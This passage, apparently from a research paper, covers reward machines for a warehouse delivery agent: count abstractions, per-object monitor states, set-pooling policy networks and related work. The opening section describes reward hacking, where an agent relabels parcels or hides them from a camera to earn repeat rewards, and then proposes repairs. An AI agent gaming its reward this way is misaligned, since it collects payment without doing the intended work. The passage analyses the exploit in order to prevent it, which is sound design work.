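Rewarding each identity once fails if the agent can have a parcel's identity changed. Suppose a machine in the warehouse prints new labels. The agent delivers a, has it relabelled as d, and delivers it again. Since d is globally fresh, its monitor starts in "untouched" and the agent earns a second point.

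The same thing can happen without a label printer. A camera system may lose sight of a parcel and assign it a new number when it reappears. An agent that earns a point for each number could then learn to hide parcels from the camera.

The exploration bonus of Donnelly and colleagues would have a similar weakness here, because each new identity creates new terms for the agent to reach.

Several repairs are possible:

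| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay only for identities on a list that the environment issues | a genuine parcel that is missing from the list earns nothing |
| Report relabel(a, d), and let d inherit a's state | the environment must detect every relabelling |
| Limit the total payment per episode | the agent gains nothing from deliveries beyond the limit, and can still reach it by cheating |

Inheritance also requires more than plain slicing. A register automaton can handle it in the same way as repacking, by replacing the stored identity.

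Rewarding completion and penalising violations both avoid this exploit, since a new identity can only add an obligation, but both favour an idle agent. A mixed reward can deal with both problems. For example, the agent could earn 1 for the first delivery of each listed parcel and lose c for each parcel still pending at the end. With c = 1, the example trace earns 2 − 1 = 1, an idle agent earns 0, and an agent that redelivers parcel a all day earns 1.

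The penalty c also determines which risks are worth taking. If the agent can deliver a parcel with probability p, picking it up has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), ignoring the time it takes. This is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should attempt any parcel it has more than a 50% chance of delivering. With c = 9, the threshold rises to 90%, so a large penalty brings back some of the idleness. This mixed reward is also an untested illustration.

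### When a count is enough

A correct reward is of little use if the agent cannot observe the state the reward depends on. For n objects whose monitors have m states each, a full record of every monitor's state has mⁿ possible values. A shorter summary gives only the number of objects in each state. These m counts add up to n, so the summary has C(n + m − 1, m − 1) possible values, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

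| Objects | States per monitor | Full record | Counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 20 | 3 | 3,486,784,401 | 231 |

The three-state rows are for the monitor that gives a reward only for first deliveries. With two states, the count is the number of pending parcels, from 0 to 10.

Counts are enough if the objects are interchangeable, meaning that swapping two objects in the same monitor state changes neither future rewards nor the effects of the agent's actions. For example, parcels would be interchangeable if they were all going to one station and the robot had an action that unloads any pending parcel.

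Counts are not enough if the agent has to choose a particular parcel. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), only b is pending, so deliver(b) earns 1 and deliver(a) earns 0. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(b), only a is pending, so deliver(a) earns 1 and deliver(b) earns 0. The count is 1 in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from it which delivery will earn the reward. Even where counts are enough for the agent, the monitor still has to store identities.

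Between these extremes, the agent can observe how many objects of each type are pending. If five of ten parcels go to a north dock and five to a south dock, the two counts have 6 × 6 = 36 possible combinations. These counts are enough to decide where to drive next if the parcels for each dock are interchangeable.

*Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021) uses this kind of symmetry to check what an agent can achieve in a known environment. The method replaces concrete objects with variables wherever only their properties and relations matter. With three blocks, for example, the single description "A is on B, and A and C have nothing on top" covers six concrete states. The savings matter because the number of states grows quickly, from 501 with five blocks to more than 58 million with ten.

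Their method also works with infinitely many possible objects, as long as the size of each state has a fixed limit. A warehouse could meet this condition if it never held more than a fixed number of parcels and delivered parcels left the state, even if new parcels kept arriving with new numbers. However, the method needs a model of how actions change the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks.

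### Attaching the monitor's state to each object

When the agent needs to know which parcel is pending, the designer can add the state of each parcel's monitor to the parcel's other features. One parcel's entry might then contain its position, destination, weight and monitor state:

(2, 3), north, 8 kg, pending

A neural network can process a set of such entries by applying the same function φ to each one and adding the results:

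h = φ(x₁, q₁) + φ(x₂, q₂) + … + φ(xₙ, qₙ)

Here xᵢ contains the features of object i and qᵢ is the state of its monitor. The policy uses h and the rest of the environment state to select an action. The order of the objects doesn't matter, and n can change during an episode. The bits in a first-order reward machine, by contrast, require a fixed input for every object.

The monitor uses the number 4711 to find the right copy of D, but the policy doesn't need that number as input. The agent can therefore apply what it learned about earlier parcels to a new one with similar features, which it couldn't do with a table of RML terms. If φ ignores xᵢ and only marks the monitor's state, h is the list of counts.

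Other ways of combining the entries keep different information. An average is the same whether one parcel out of two is pending or five out of ten. A maximum can show whether any parcel is pending, but not how many. That is enough to decide whether the agent can safely end the episode, and unlike a sum, a maximum does not grow with the number of parcels.

The environment must supply features for every pending object, including those the agent cannot currently see. If a parcel's entry lacks its destination, knowing that the parcel is pending does not help the agent decide where to take it.

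### Policies for varying numbers of objects

A network that accepts any number of objects may still work poorly with more objects than it saw in training. Mattes and colleagues report that earlier robot policies of this kind completed at most 75% of tasks with six objects and at most 36% with eight, on different benchmarks. They also cite theoretical work showing that networks pooling information from every object can fail on larger sets.

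Their own system starts with a skill that can place a single cube and keeps that skill's weights fixed. One learned policy selects the next cube, and another adjusts the skill's inputs and actions to take nearby cubes into account. The second policy computes scores for each of the other cubes and keeps the minimum of each score across those cubes. A neighbour five centimetres away therefore gives the same score whether the scene has three cubes or thirty. After training with at most nine cubes, the system could arrange up to thirty on one of its robots.

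Each neighbouring cube's features include whether it is in place, which is close to attaching a monitor's state to each object. But the system can read this feature from the current scene, and the tasks have no temporal specification. In the delivery task, an untouched parcel and a delivered one might look the same, so the agent would need the monitor's state to tell them apart.

Work on temporal tasks has mostly made the instructions flexible instead. In preliminary experiments, *LTL2Action* (2021) represented each proposition by its features rather than by an arbitrary code, and the agent could then follow instructions about objects it had not seen in training. In *PlatoLTL* (2026), Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues treat propositions as instances of predicates with parameters, and give the parameters to the policy as part of its goal. They tested the method on robotic manipulation and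 on navigation with several drones.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) encodes a whole reward machine as a graph, with its states as nodes and its transitions as edges, and processes it with a graph neural network. A single policy can then follow machines of different shapes in grid worlds with different numbers of rooms and objects.

Random combinations of tasks and worlds made poor training data, because the objects a task needed were often absent or out of reach. Only 2.7% of these combinations were solvable, and training on them taught the agent almost nothing. When the tasks mentioned only objects present in the world, 83.4% were solvable, and the trained agent solved about 92% of a hand-designed test set. Methods that adapted the training problems to the agent's ability did well in both settings.

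The propositions in these machines describe kinds of objects, such as "the agent is carrying a red ball". That proposition is true whichever red ball the agent carries, so a machine cannot require the agent to deliver the same ball it picked up. Li and colleagues also use a fixed list of propositions, and leave formal languages with objects and relations to future work. In one of their tasks, the robot must pick up a red, a blue and a green box, and the reward machine names each box separately.

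A delivery agent needs to remember which parcels are pending. A graph of the reward machine D would not show this, because it has two nodes before the episode ends, however many parcels the warehouse contains. The information would have to come from the monitor states attached to the parcels. None of these systems combines such a set of objects with a temporal specification, so how well an agent would learn from the combination is untested.
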